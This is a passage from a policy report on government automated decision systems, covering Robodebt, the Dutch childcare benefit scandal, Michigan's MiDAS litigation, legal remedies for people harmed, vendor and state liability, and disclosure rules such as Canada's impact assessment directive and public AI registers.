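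The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its findings of corruption required proof only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both had made important statements during the investigation that a criminal court could not use against them, and the Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the remaining evidence was too weak. The Royal Commission had also sent referrals to federal police and several other bodies, which have finished their investigations, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

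The opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) complained after the first settlement that no minister had lost office or faced any other sanction over Robodebt. He contrasted this with the Netherlands, where the whole government had resigned.

### The Dutch recovery rule and risk model

The Dutch childcare benefit pays part of the cost of care for parents who work or study. The tax administration paid it in advance, using estimates of a family's income and childcare costs, and settled the final amount later. Parents had to pay the rest of the childcare costs themselves and prove that they had.

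If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of childcare costs, the Dutch tax administration often decided that they had no right to any benefit for the year and reclaimed all of it. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €11,000, leaving her to pay €1,000, but she can prove only €700 of her payments. Under this rule, she owes €11,000 because she cannot prove that she paid the other €300. A proportionate calculation would reduce the benefit by 300/12,000, or 2.5 percent, and she would owe €275.

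From 2013, the tax administration also used a risk classification model to help decide whom to investigate. The model learned from past cases and scored applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Staff then checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax administration had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it did not need. In May 2018, the administration still held these records for about 1.4 million people.

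However, the model did not select all the families who were harmed. In 2014 a fraud team investigating a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of around 300 families who used it. The tax administration treated parents as suspects because they used the agency, before establishing what each family had done. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. These practices followed political demands for tougher enforcement after a 2013 scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs.

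### The Dutch warnings and the end of the rule

Parents had challenged recoveries in court for years, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, warned in an internal memo that the administration had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020.

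The National Ombudsman published a highly critical report on the same group of families in August 2017 and recommended compensation. The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL began covering the story in 2018, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing the government for documents.

The Council of State reversed its position on 23 October 2019. It ruled that the law allowed the tax administration to set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had demonstrably paid. The following month, a government advisory committee concluded that the tax administration had shown "institutional bias" against the Eindhoven families.

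### Who answered in the Netherlands

The minister responsible for the tax administration, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing strict legislation and the courts for upholding harsh decisions.

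The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on 15 January 2021, which was a stronger public acknowledgement than anything that happened in Australia. But an election was already due in March, and the cabinet stayed on as a caretaker government. Rutte's party won the election, and he led the next cabinet.

The Dutch case did not lead to criminal trials either. The finance ministry had reported its own tax administration for possible offences, but prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open an investigation. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality. One part of the state was paying another, so no official paid anything personally.

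In December 2020, the government had promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent, estimating that there were about 26,000 of them. By early 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had recognised around 40,000 of them as victims. The expected cost had risen from €500 million to well over €5 billion. Many parents were still waiting for an assessment of their full losses, which takes much longer than the flat payment. In December 2024, Palmen became the minister in charge of redress.

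### From warning to stop

How long the two governments took to act depends on which warning the period is measured from. In the table, the period ends with the *Amato* orders of November 2019 for Robodebt and the Council of State's ruling of October 2019 for the Netherlands. The Dutch ruling ended the all-or-nothing rule but did not yet repair the damage.

| Warning | Date | Time until the stop |
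|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: internal legal advice | November 2014 | 5 years |
| Robodebt: heavy public criticism | End of 2016 | Almost 3 years |
| Robodebt: about 29 tribunal decisions | By May 2017 | 2 years 6 months |
| Robodebt: Clayton Utz advice | August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |
| Robodebt: Solicitor-General's advice | September 2019 | 2 months |
| Netherlands: Palmen memo | March 2017 | 2 years 7 months |
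| Netherlands: Ombudsman's report | August 2017 | 2 years 2 months |

The Australian delay was longer because the first warning came before the scheme had started. Dutch families were at risk for longer than the figures show, since tax officials had been applying the all-or-nothing rule for years before Palmen wrote her memo.

Australian officials failed to pass on the warnings they had, so more warnings would probably not have helped much. The Ombudsman did not receive the 2014 advice when he first asked, and Human Services did not receive the Clayton Utz advice. In the Netherlands, the Ombudsman had the essential facts and published them, but could only recommend a remedy. In both countries, the disputed rule ended only because of a court case.

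### What the software did and what people did

Robodebt's software matched records, divided annual pay by the number of fortnights and sent letters, as its designers intended. A caseworker following the same rule with a calculator would have reached the same false debts. People decided to use averages as proof, to make recipients disprove the debts, and to continue after the tribunal had rejected the method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell always intended "automatic default averaging" to be central to the scheme.

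Automation still made a difference, because caseworkers would have struggled to carry out more than a million reviews, and some would probably have noticed that an old payslip or a gap in someone's employment explained the discrepancy. By removing that work, the government made it easy to accuse people, who then had to prove their innocence.

The software's role was narrower in the Netherlands, where a risk model influenced who was investigated, but it was worse in one respect, because the model's use of nationality made that selection discriminatory. The size of the debts came from the recovery rule and the courts that upheld it, not from the model. The officials who ran the fraud investigations, rather than the model, decided to treat everyone who used a particular childminding agency as a suspect.

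Removing nationality from the model would have made selection fairer, but a parent with €300 missing could still have lost the entire benefit. A proportionate recovery rule would have made mistaken investigations far less ruinous, although foreign parents would still have faced more of them.

Testing only the software would not have prevented either scandal. An audit of Robodebt's code could have confirmed that it divided every salary correctly, but the auditor could have found the fault only by also comparing the calculation with the Social Security Act.

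## What does the state owe the people it harms?

A state that makes an unlawful automated decision may have to treat the decision as having no effect, repay money it took from the person affected, and pay damages for carelessness, abuse of power, or breach of a constitutional or human right. Having the decision set aside is usually easiest, because the claimant only has to prove that it was unlawful. Damages require more proof and take longer. Robodebt's victims won their first court orders in 2019 but were still waiting for most of their compensation in 2026.

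The details vary between countries. The rules below on the first three remedies come from common-law countries such as England and Australia, where judges developed much of this law case by case.

### Setting the decision aside

A claimant who asks a court to set a decision aside must show a legal flaw, such as a misread statute or an unfair procedure, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Merits review is even more useful for claimants, because they only have to persuade the tribunal that the result was wrong.

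The hard part of challenging an automated decision is often finding out what went wrong before the appeal deadline. A claimant who knows which rule the program applied can compare it with the statute. If the program learned patterns from old cases, there may be no rule to read, and usually only the agency or its supplier can test how the program behaves.

Once one claimant finds a fault in an automated program, others can prove their cases more easily because the program treated them all the same way. But one claimant's win does not by itself help anyone else, as Robodebt's early tribunal cases showed.

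### Getting the money back

Restitution is the return of money that someone has no legal basis for keeping. In *Woolwich Equitable Building Society v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1992), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, held that a taxpayer who pays an unlawful tax demand can recover the money as of right. The taxpayer has to prove that they paid and that the demand had no legal basis, but not that the tax office was at fault.

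Automation causes fewer difficulties here, since an agency that collects debts by computer normally has a record of what it took. The main dispute is likely to be over how much of the debt was genuine. If an agency used an unlawful method to calculate a debt, only part of which was owed, someone has to recalculate it from proper records.

Restitution covers only what the state received. A man who sold his car to pay a false debt gets back the payment, perhaps with interest, but not the car. If an agency wrongly refused a woman a benefit, restitution gives her nothing because she paid nothing. She needs a new decision and back payments.

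### Damages for negligence or abuse of office

To win damages for negligence, a claimant must prove that the agency owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. An unlawful decision may not be negligent, since an official can take careful advice and still get the law wrong. Courts also hesitate to impose a duty of care on agencies carrying out a statute, partly because the statute often provides its own appeals. Courts are more willing to compensate physical injury than purely financial loss, which is what most people suffer when a benefit stops.

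Misfeasance in public office, the common-law claim for abuse of power, is harder to prove. The claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful and would probably harm someone, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Because a program cannot have either state of mind, the claimant has to find a person who had one, typically someone who approved the system or kept it running after a warning. The evidence is usually in internal emails and legal advice. Robodebt's claimants got this evidence largely because a royal commission had made such documents public.

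Claimants may also struggle to prove causation. Courts generally ask whether the loss would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. If caseworkers would have applied the same faulty rule by hand, an agency can argue that automating it made no difference. A claimant therefore has a stronger case if she challenges the rule as well as its automation.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

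Michigan's MiDAS system led to years of litigation over who should pay for false accusations. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules.

MiDAS compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had said when they applied for unemployment benefits. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which they had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency, although it had no way of determining intent. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

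MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of overpayments. The notices explained why the agency thought it had paid too much, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. The agency demanded the benefits back and added a penalty of two to four times their value. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment. If the claimant still did not pay, MiDAS arranged to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

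Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May, and she did not reply. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails, but she was no longer claiming benefits at the time.

Some of the findings relied on the same kind of arithmetic as Robodebt. In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was halfway through reviewing cases that the computer had flagged but staff had also handled. It found that it had averaged quarterly wage information in 72 percent of the cases it reversed (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

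### How many findings were wrong

The often-quoted 93 percent error rate comes from an early review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the results of the agency's later, much larger review, which covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
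|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer had started the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed 43,928 findings. Some people had more than one case, so if the reversals were spread evenly, they affected roughly 35,000 people. This is lower than Ng's figure of more than 40,000, but the review left out people who had appealed, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2017).

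The agency reversed almost half of the findings that involved an investigator. This was a smaller share than for findings made without one, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. One likely reason for the reversals is that staff could use the same logic trees as the computer, so they did not always make a fresh judgement.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The settlement of a federal lawsuit, announced in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), later made the change binding. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports more than $20.8 million in refunds. The state also dropped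 criminal charges against 186 people.

### Proving what the program did

Claimants in Michigan had trouble establishing even whether a person had handled their case. Kristen Mendyk, who sued alongside Cahoo, faced three fraud findings. An agency witness reviewed her file and concluded that an examiner had made them. But the system's log labeled each change in her case's status "batch", which meant the step was automatic. The changes took only seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Without the log, she would have had little evidence to counter the witness's account.

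Officials also refused to explain why MiDAS had falsely accused so many people. Government Technology reported that records released under Michigan's freedom of information law helped explain the false accusations. The records also showed that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings. That would be important evidence of fault in a negligence claim.

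Connecting the fault to a particular official was even harder. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had listened. The court could not tell whether he had given this advice to the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to her predecessor or to both.

Both Geskey and Moffett-Massey eventually escaped personal liability. Officials in the United States have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In June 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that no earlier case had made it clear to the two supervisors that these procedures were unlawful, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal, and had lost money only months or years later. The court did not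 decide whether the notices were constitutional. By then, a lower court had also refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected.

### Damages for breach of a constitutional right

The successful claim was against the state itself. Grant Bauserman had received unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency accused him of fraud and told him he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while his appeal was unresolved. In September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned his money.

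The decision had already been set aside and Bauserman's money repaid. He also wanted damages, because the state had taken his property without proper notice or a hearing. Michigan's constitution forbids this through its due process guarantee, but it does not mention damages.

In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights. They made exceptions for cases where the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or where another branch already provides a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

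The agency argued that the unemployment statute already gave claimants an appeal. The majority replied that this appeal concerned entitlement to benefits, whereas Bauserman was complaining that the system seized property without due process. The majority also held that the state is responsible for its agents' actions even when they are not following an official policy. A person harmed by a program therefore does not have to take the difficult step of tracing a faulty rule back to a policy that senior officials adopted.

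She still has to prove that the state violated her rights and that this caused her loss. Bauserman never had to prove either at trial. The court assumed his allegations were true when it decided whether the law allowed his claim.

Three justices dissented. Justice Viviano, joined by Justice Zahra, argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages, although courts can order the state to stop acting unconstitutionally. He also thought the majority's test gave lawmakers no guidance, because a remedy would be adequate only if it matched what the court would have created. Justice Clement would have kept an older, multi-factor test and denied damages under it. These are serious objections to judges expanding the state's liability, but an order to stop would have done little for Bauserman, because the agency had already taken and returned his money.

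Federal law offers much less. The US Supreme Court nearly ended claims for damages based directly on the federal constitution in *Egbert v. Boule*, decided the same year (Federalist Society, *State Court Docket Watch*, 2022). The Michigan ruling does not help people wronged by a federal agency.

### Who shared the settlement

The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported. That averages $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, said they would all receive more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event.

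Far more people had been falsely accused, but anyone suing the state had to act within six months, which excluded many of them. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that this period began when the state first took someone's property. This was better for claimants than starting it with a notice they might never have seen. Bauserman filed his suit on 9 September 2015, so the settlement covered only people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March, as The Michigan Star's *Michigan Court Approves $20 Million Unemployment Fraud Settlement* (2023) reported. Someone who first lost a tax refund in February 2015 could get the money back but had no share in the settlement. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people eligible.

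Even after paying damages, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency faced a class action in which more than 23,000 people claimed that it had wrongly asked them to repay pandemic benefits before determining whether they had appealed. A preliminary settlement would pay them an average of just over $1,400 each, according to the agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

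### What a contract with a vendor can shift

Private contractors helped build MiDAS, but Michigan still had to refund the money and pay the settlement. A contract binds the agency and its supplier, not the claimant. The legislature gave the agency the power to decide and the duties that go with it, and the agency cannot transfer those duties by contract. Otherwise a claimant could lose her remedy because of a contract she never saw.

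A contract can still determine who ultimately pays. The vendor can promise to reimburse the agency for claims arising from the vendor's errors, or guarantee that the system complies with the law. The agency can also require the vendor to keep logs, fix faults within a set time, and open its code to auditors and courts. Without these terms, the agency may be unable to explain its decisions in court.

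Responsibility for designing MiDAS was divided. FAST Enterprises, a software company, configured almost the whole system, but the agency supplied the logic trees. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised the agency and managed the project. It recommended spreading a worker's earnings evenly when better information was missing, and changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. It also recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. But the request for bids that CSG helped prepare required a system that could decide every type of issue without staff.

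CSG and FAST both argued that the agency alone had caused the harm. In March 2021, in its second ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims on that basis. A company can share responsibility if it contributed to the harm and could have foreseen what the agency would do. The court found enough evidence against CSG because the agency could naturally be expected to follow CSG's expert advice. The case against FAST was weaker because the company may have had little control over policy, but it was strong enough to continue.

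FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue. The court answered with a line from an earlier appeal: "MiDAS did not create itself." FAST could not defend itself by saying that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, because that defence protects companies that rely on the law as it stands, not on a customer's orders. FAST's position was worse because it had promised in its contract that its letter templates would meet legal requirements on delivery.

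The plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2024 after a settlement, before any court made a final ruling on the companies' liability (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The 2021 ruling suggests that claimants can sometimes sue a vendor as well as the state, but not that hiring a vendor relieves the state of responsibility.

### When is a computer's act the act of the state?

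International law has its own rules on attribution. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set them out in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. Under the articles, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs, from the national parliament to a local benefits office. Article 5 does the same for bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a company that runs a prison. Under article 7, the state remains responsible even if an organ or such a body exceeds its powers or disobeys instructions while acting in its official capacity. Article 8 also covers private parties that act on the state's instructions or under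 its direction or control.

None of these rules requires an official to have chosen the particular act. Suppose a European benefits agency ran a copy of MiDAS. Because the agency is an organ of the state, the notices it issued and the money it took would be the state's acts, even if no official saw the file. The agency also could not avoid responsibility by showing that the program had departed from its specification. In the Australian *Pintarich* ruling, by contrast, the tax office was not bound by its own letter because no official had reached a decision.

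*From Outer Space to Algorithms* (Gawłowicz, 2026) argues that harm is harder to attribute to the state when a private company built the system and it operates with some autonomy. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for wrongs by private parties only if it effectively controls the specific operation in which they commit them. An agency rarely has this kind of control over each output of a system.

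The Nicaragua test applies to the acts of private parties. When an agency issues a decision, that decision is the agency's own act, even if a company wrote the code. The test becomes relevant if the company itself causes the harm, for example by leaking the data of people who applied for benefits.

Proving that the state has breached an obligation is often harder. A debt that is unlawful under domestic law is not automatically an international wrong. Under the Commission's articles, whether the state must have been at fault depends on the obligation. A state can break a rule against taking property without a legal basis through a program that nobody intended to misuse, but other obligations only require it to take reasonable care.

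Gawłowicz would rely mainly on that duty of care, which lawyers call due diligence. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. For an automated system, due diligence would mean testing for bias, checking the data, arranging human oversight and giving people a way to seek redress. A state would then be responsible for governing the system badly, even if nobody could trace a particular output to an official.

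### The duty to stop and repair

A state that commits an international wrong must stop it if it is still going on, and offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances require them. It must also make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as an apology.

Michigan's response can be measured against this standard, although the MiDAS litigation was under American law. The agency stopped the automatic findings, agreed not to resume them, returned money and paid compensation. But full reparation should remove the consequences of the wrong as far as possible, and a six-month deadline left many people with only a refund. Gawłowicz adds that algorithms often cause continuing harm to whole groups. Payments to individuals may not repair systemic discrimination or lost trust in public institutions.

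The Commission's articles mainly govern claims between states, so individuals usually rely on human rights treaties. People in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. National judges can apply the same rights, as a Dutch court did in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

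### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe also has a treaty specifically on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union were among the first to sign. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have done so.

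The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, so a government cannot avoid it by outsourcing. Its members must provide effective remedies when the use of AI systems violates human rights. They must also document systems that could significantly affect those rights and give affected people enough information to contest a decision. These requirements would address the difficulty Michigan's claimants had in finding out what MiDAS had done. But the convention does not set up a court to hear individual complaints, so people seeking a remedy would depend on each country's own law.

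The convention also has large exemptions. Members do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. It does not cover national defence. A government would struggle to argue that a system for assessing unemployment benefits protects national security, but it could more plausibly argue this for a system that screens visa applicants.

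The treaty's definition of AI may exclude more of the systems that have caused scandals. It covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. MiDAS followed logic trees and Robodebt divided annual pay by 26, which arguably isn't inference, so both might fall outside the definition.

### Should agencies be liable like space-faring states?

Some of these gaps would matter less if the state had to pay for harm regardless of who was at fault. Space law comes close to this. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The launching state is liable for damage to another state's objects in space only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible,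 was at fault.

In 1978 Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered debris across northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million without having to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

Gawłowicz argues that administrative law should draw on the liability system in space law. Space operators and public agencies both use risky technology that they cannot fully control, and both depend on private companies. In space law the victim deals with the state, which can then recover the money from the company. Because states have to pay, they have a reason to license and supervise operators. She thinks a government that chooses to use AI should also be the final guarantor, so that nobody goes without compensation because responsibility is divided between the agency, the developer and the supplier.

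Her actual proposal for administrative law is milder than absolute liability because it centres on due diligence. Suppose an agency tests its system thoroughly, but a rare combination of facts still produces a false debt, and the claimant loses her home. Under strict liability, meaning liability without fault, the agency would have to compensate her. Under due diligence, it might owe her only a refund because it had taken every reasonable step.

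The case for strict liability is that claimants cannot inspect the system and are badly placed to prove fault, while the state chose the system, saves money by using it and can spread the cost of its errors across all taxpayers. Michigan's claimants spent years arguing about who had designed which part of MiDAS, and strict liability would have made much of that argument unnecessary.

But falling satellites are rare, while benefits agencies make mistakes every day. If the invented agency from earlier in this report paid $500 for each of its 4,000 monthly errors, it would spend $24 million a year. Some of that money might come out of benefits. The threat of damages may also do little to change officials' behaviour, because officials do not pay them personally.

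Strict liability that applied only to automated decisions could discourage agencies from automating even when automation is more accurate. Suppose a system makes 4,000 mistakes a month where caseworkers would have made 6,000. The agency would have to pay for every mistake the system made, but for a caseworker's mistake only if the claimant could show negligence. It might then save money by going back to caseworkers, even though they would harm more people. Applying strict liability to every decision would remove this incentive but would cost more.

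Strict liability also needs a clear definition of error. This is easy when a program miscalculates a pension, since anyone can redo the sum. In a discretionary decision, such as whether a family's circumstances were exceptional, two careful officials might reach different answers. A court would first have to decide whether the system's answer was wrong, and the claimant would again need to know how the system had reached it.

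## What must agencies disclose about their systems, and do they?

Agencies owe information about their systems to the people affected, the public, the officials who approve a launch, auditors, and regulators or parliaments. Canada requires its departments to assess automated systems before using them. The UK and the US publish records of the tools their agencies run. Compliance is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know how many systems an agency should have disclosed. Australia's information regulator tried to measure it in October 2025 and found that only 4 of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed that they did so.

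### What each reader can do with the information

Someone who receives a refusal needs notice that a computer was involved and reasons for the result. If she knows that a program made the decision, she can ask which rule it applied and what data it used. Reasons help her decide whether to appeal and what evidence to bring. Someone who received a Robodebt letter and learned that the agency had averaged her annual pay could look for payslips showing when she had earned it. If the agency told her only that she owed money, she could not tell where the mistake was.

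*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people are more willing to accept a decision, even an adverse one, when the authority explains it intelligibly. However, a clear but mistaken explanation may persuade someone to pay a debt she does not owe, so the explanation has to include facts she can check. If a system is too complex for anyone to explain each output, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles that state what it is meant to do and what it will not do. People facing serious consequences would still get a short letter of reasons and a predictable way to have someone review the decision.

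A public register lets people who have no case of their own find out which systems agencies use. A journalist can learn that a system exists before anyone complains about it, and a lawyer with one client can look for other people in the same position.

An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm and how, completed before the system is used. Officials who read it can still redesign the system or refuse to launch it. If the agency publishes the assessment, outsiders can later compare the predicted harms with those that occurred.

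Auditors and courts need more detailed records, such as the log showing that MiDAS had changed the status of Kristen Mendyk's case automatically. They may also need to run the software, but a supplier may resist by claiming trade secrets. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department using proprietary software to keep every released version. The government also retains the right to test the software, or let outside experts test it, for an audit, investigation or court case.

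A regulator or parliament that receives reports of failures can press the agency to change a faulty rule, instead of leaving claimants to challenge the resulting decisions one by one. The Australian Parliament will get some of this information about the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), because the scheme's annual report must cover the automated actions that the chief executive replaced.

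### How Canada scores a system

Canada launched its directive in 2019 and has applied it to new systems since April 2020. It amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable and strengthen testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, an article by Button, a company that sells AI services to governments.

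A department first completes a questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and repeats it before launch to check that the answers match the system it actually built. It must publish the final results, then review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the scoring method:

- The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.
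- It answers another 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77 points.
- If it earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score.
- The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

Questions about data and effects on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points, while questions about the type of decision account for only 8.

Suppose the invented benefits agency scores 90 risk points, or 53 percent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the agency also earns 62 safeguard points, just over the 80 percent threshold, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

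The difference matters because the directive's requirements depend on the level. The table shows the current score bands and the main controls. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review from Level II upwards, and Button lists the approvals for Levels II to IV.

| Impact level | Score | Can the system decide alone? | Expert review | Approval to launch |
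|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Yes | No | None in the 2023 text |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Yes | Yes | Deputy minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | No | Yes | Deputy minister |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | No | Yes | Treasury Board |

A deputy minister is the senior public servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. The 2023 text required no special approval at Level II, so the 2025 amendments appear to have tightened that rule.

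The deduction lets the invented agency avoid the requirement that a human make the final decision. This could be reasonable if its safeguards work, but the agency earns the points for its answers about the safeguards, not for evidence of how well they perform. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it means that not knowing the answer to a question about risk can lower the impact level.

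Disclosure requirements also depend on a system's level. The 2023 text required no advance notice at Level I. Above that, departments had to announce in plain language, through every channel they used to deliver the service, that an automated system would be involved. Departments could publish a general explanation of common results at the lowest level, but at the highest they had to give anyone denied a benefit an explanation with the decision. They also had to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems were.

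The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board decides what happens to departments that break it, and the board's own secretariat oversees compliance. Button reports that official reviews have criticised the directive for lacking independent enforcement, setting a vague standard for a "meaningful explanation", and letting departments score their own systems. Button adds that the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making.

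### The UK, US and Canadian registers

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. According to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, it is a two-part template with a plain summary for the public and more detailed information for experts. Publication under the standard became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length public bodies.

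By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government had promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March 2025. According to the article, it kept that promise. The promise did not cover departments' associated public bodies, or tools that departments had failed to identify.

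US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order (Brookings, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*). Laws and White House memos now specify the duty in more detail. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Of these, 1,818 were in operation or being trialed (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

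It is unclear how much of that growth came from new systems. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that better reporting and new uses had probably contributed, along with a sharp increase in NASA's inventory. FedScoop also found large differences in how agencies disclosed "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum standards for managing risk. Some agencies may run more of these systems than others, or agencies may interpret the label differently.

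The inventory also has deliberate gaps. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, called it "impracticable" to report each use of commercial off-the-shelf software. Agencies can instead certify that such uses exist, although they must still list each high-impact use. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this certification. In an earlier audit, GAO, the congressional watchdog, recommended that 15 agencies update their inventories to include required information and check the data against federal guidance.

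Canada launched a public AI register in November 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register lists more than 400 projects and systems, from early research to tools already in use, according to CDO Magazine.

These totals can't be used to measure compliance, because nobody has independently counted the systems that should be listed. They also measure different things, so 3,611 American entries and 125 British records do not show that the United States is more open. A list of AI uses can also include systems that decide nothing and omit some that make decisions. The American inventory includes chatbots and tools for summarising text, which may never decide anyone's case, while a fixed-rule program like Robodebt may not count as AI.

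### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. An authority must register its use of such a system in an EU database before starting, and may not use a system that the supplier has not registered.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment has to cover:

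- how, for how long and how often they will use the system
- who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
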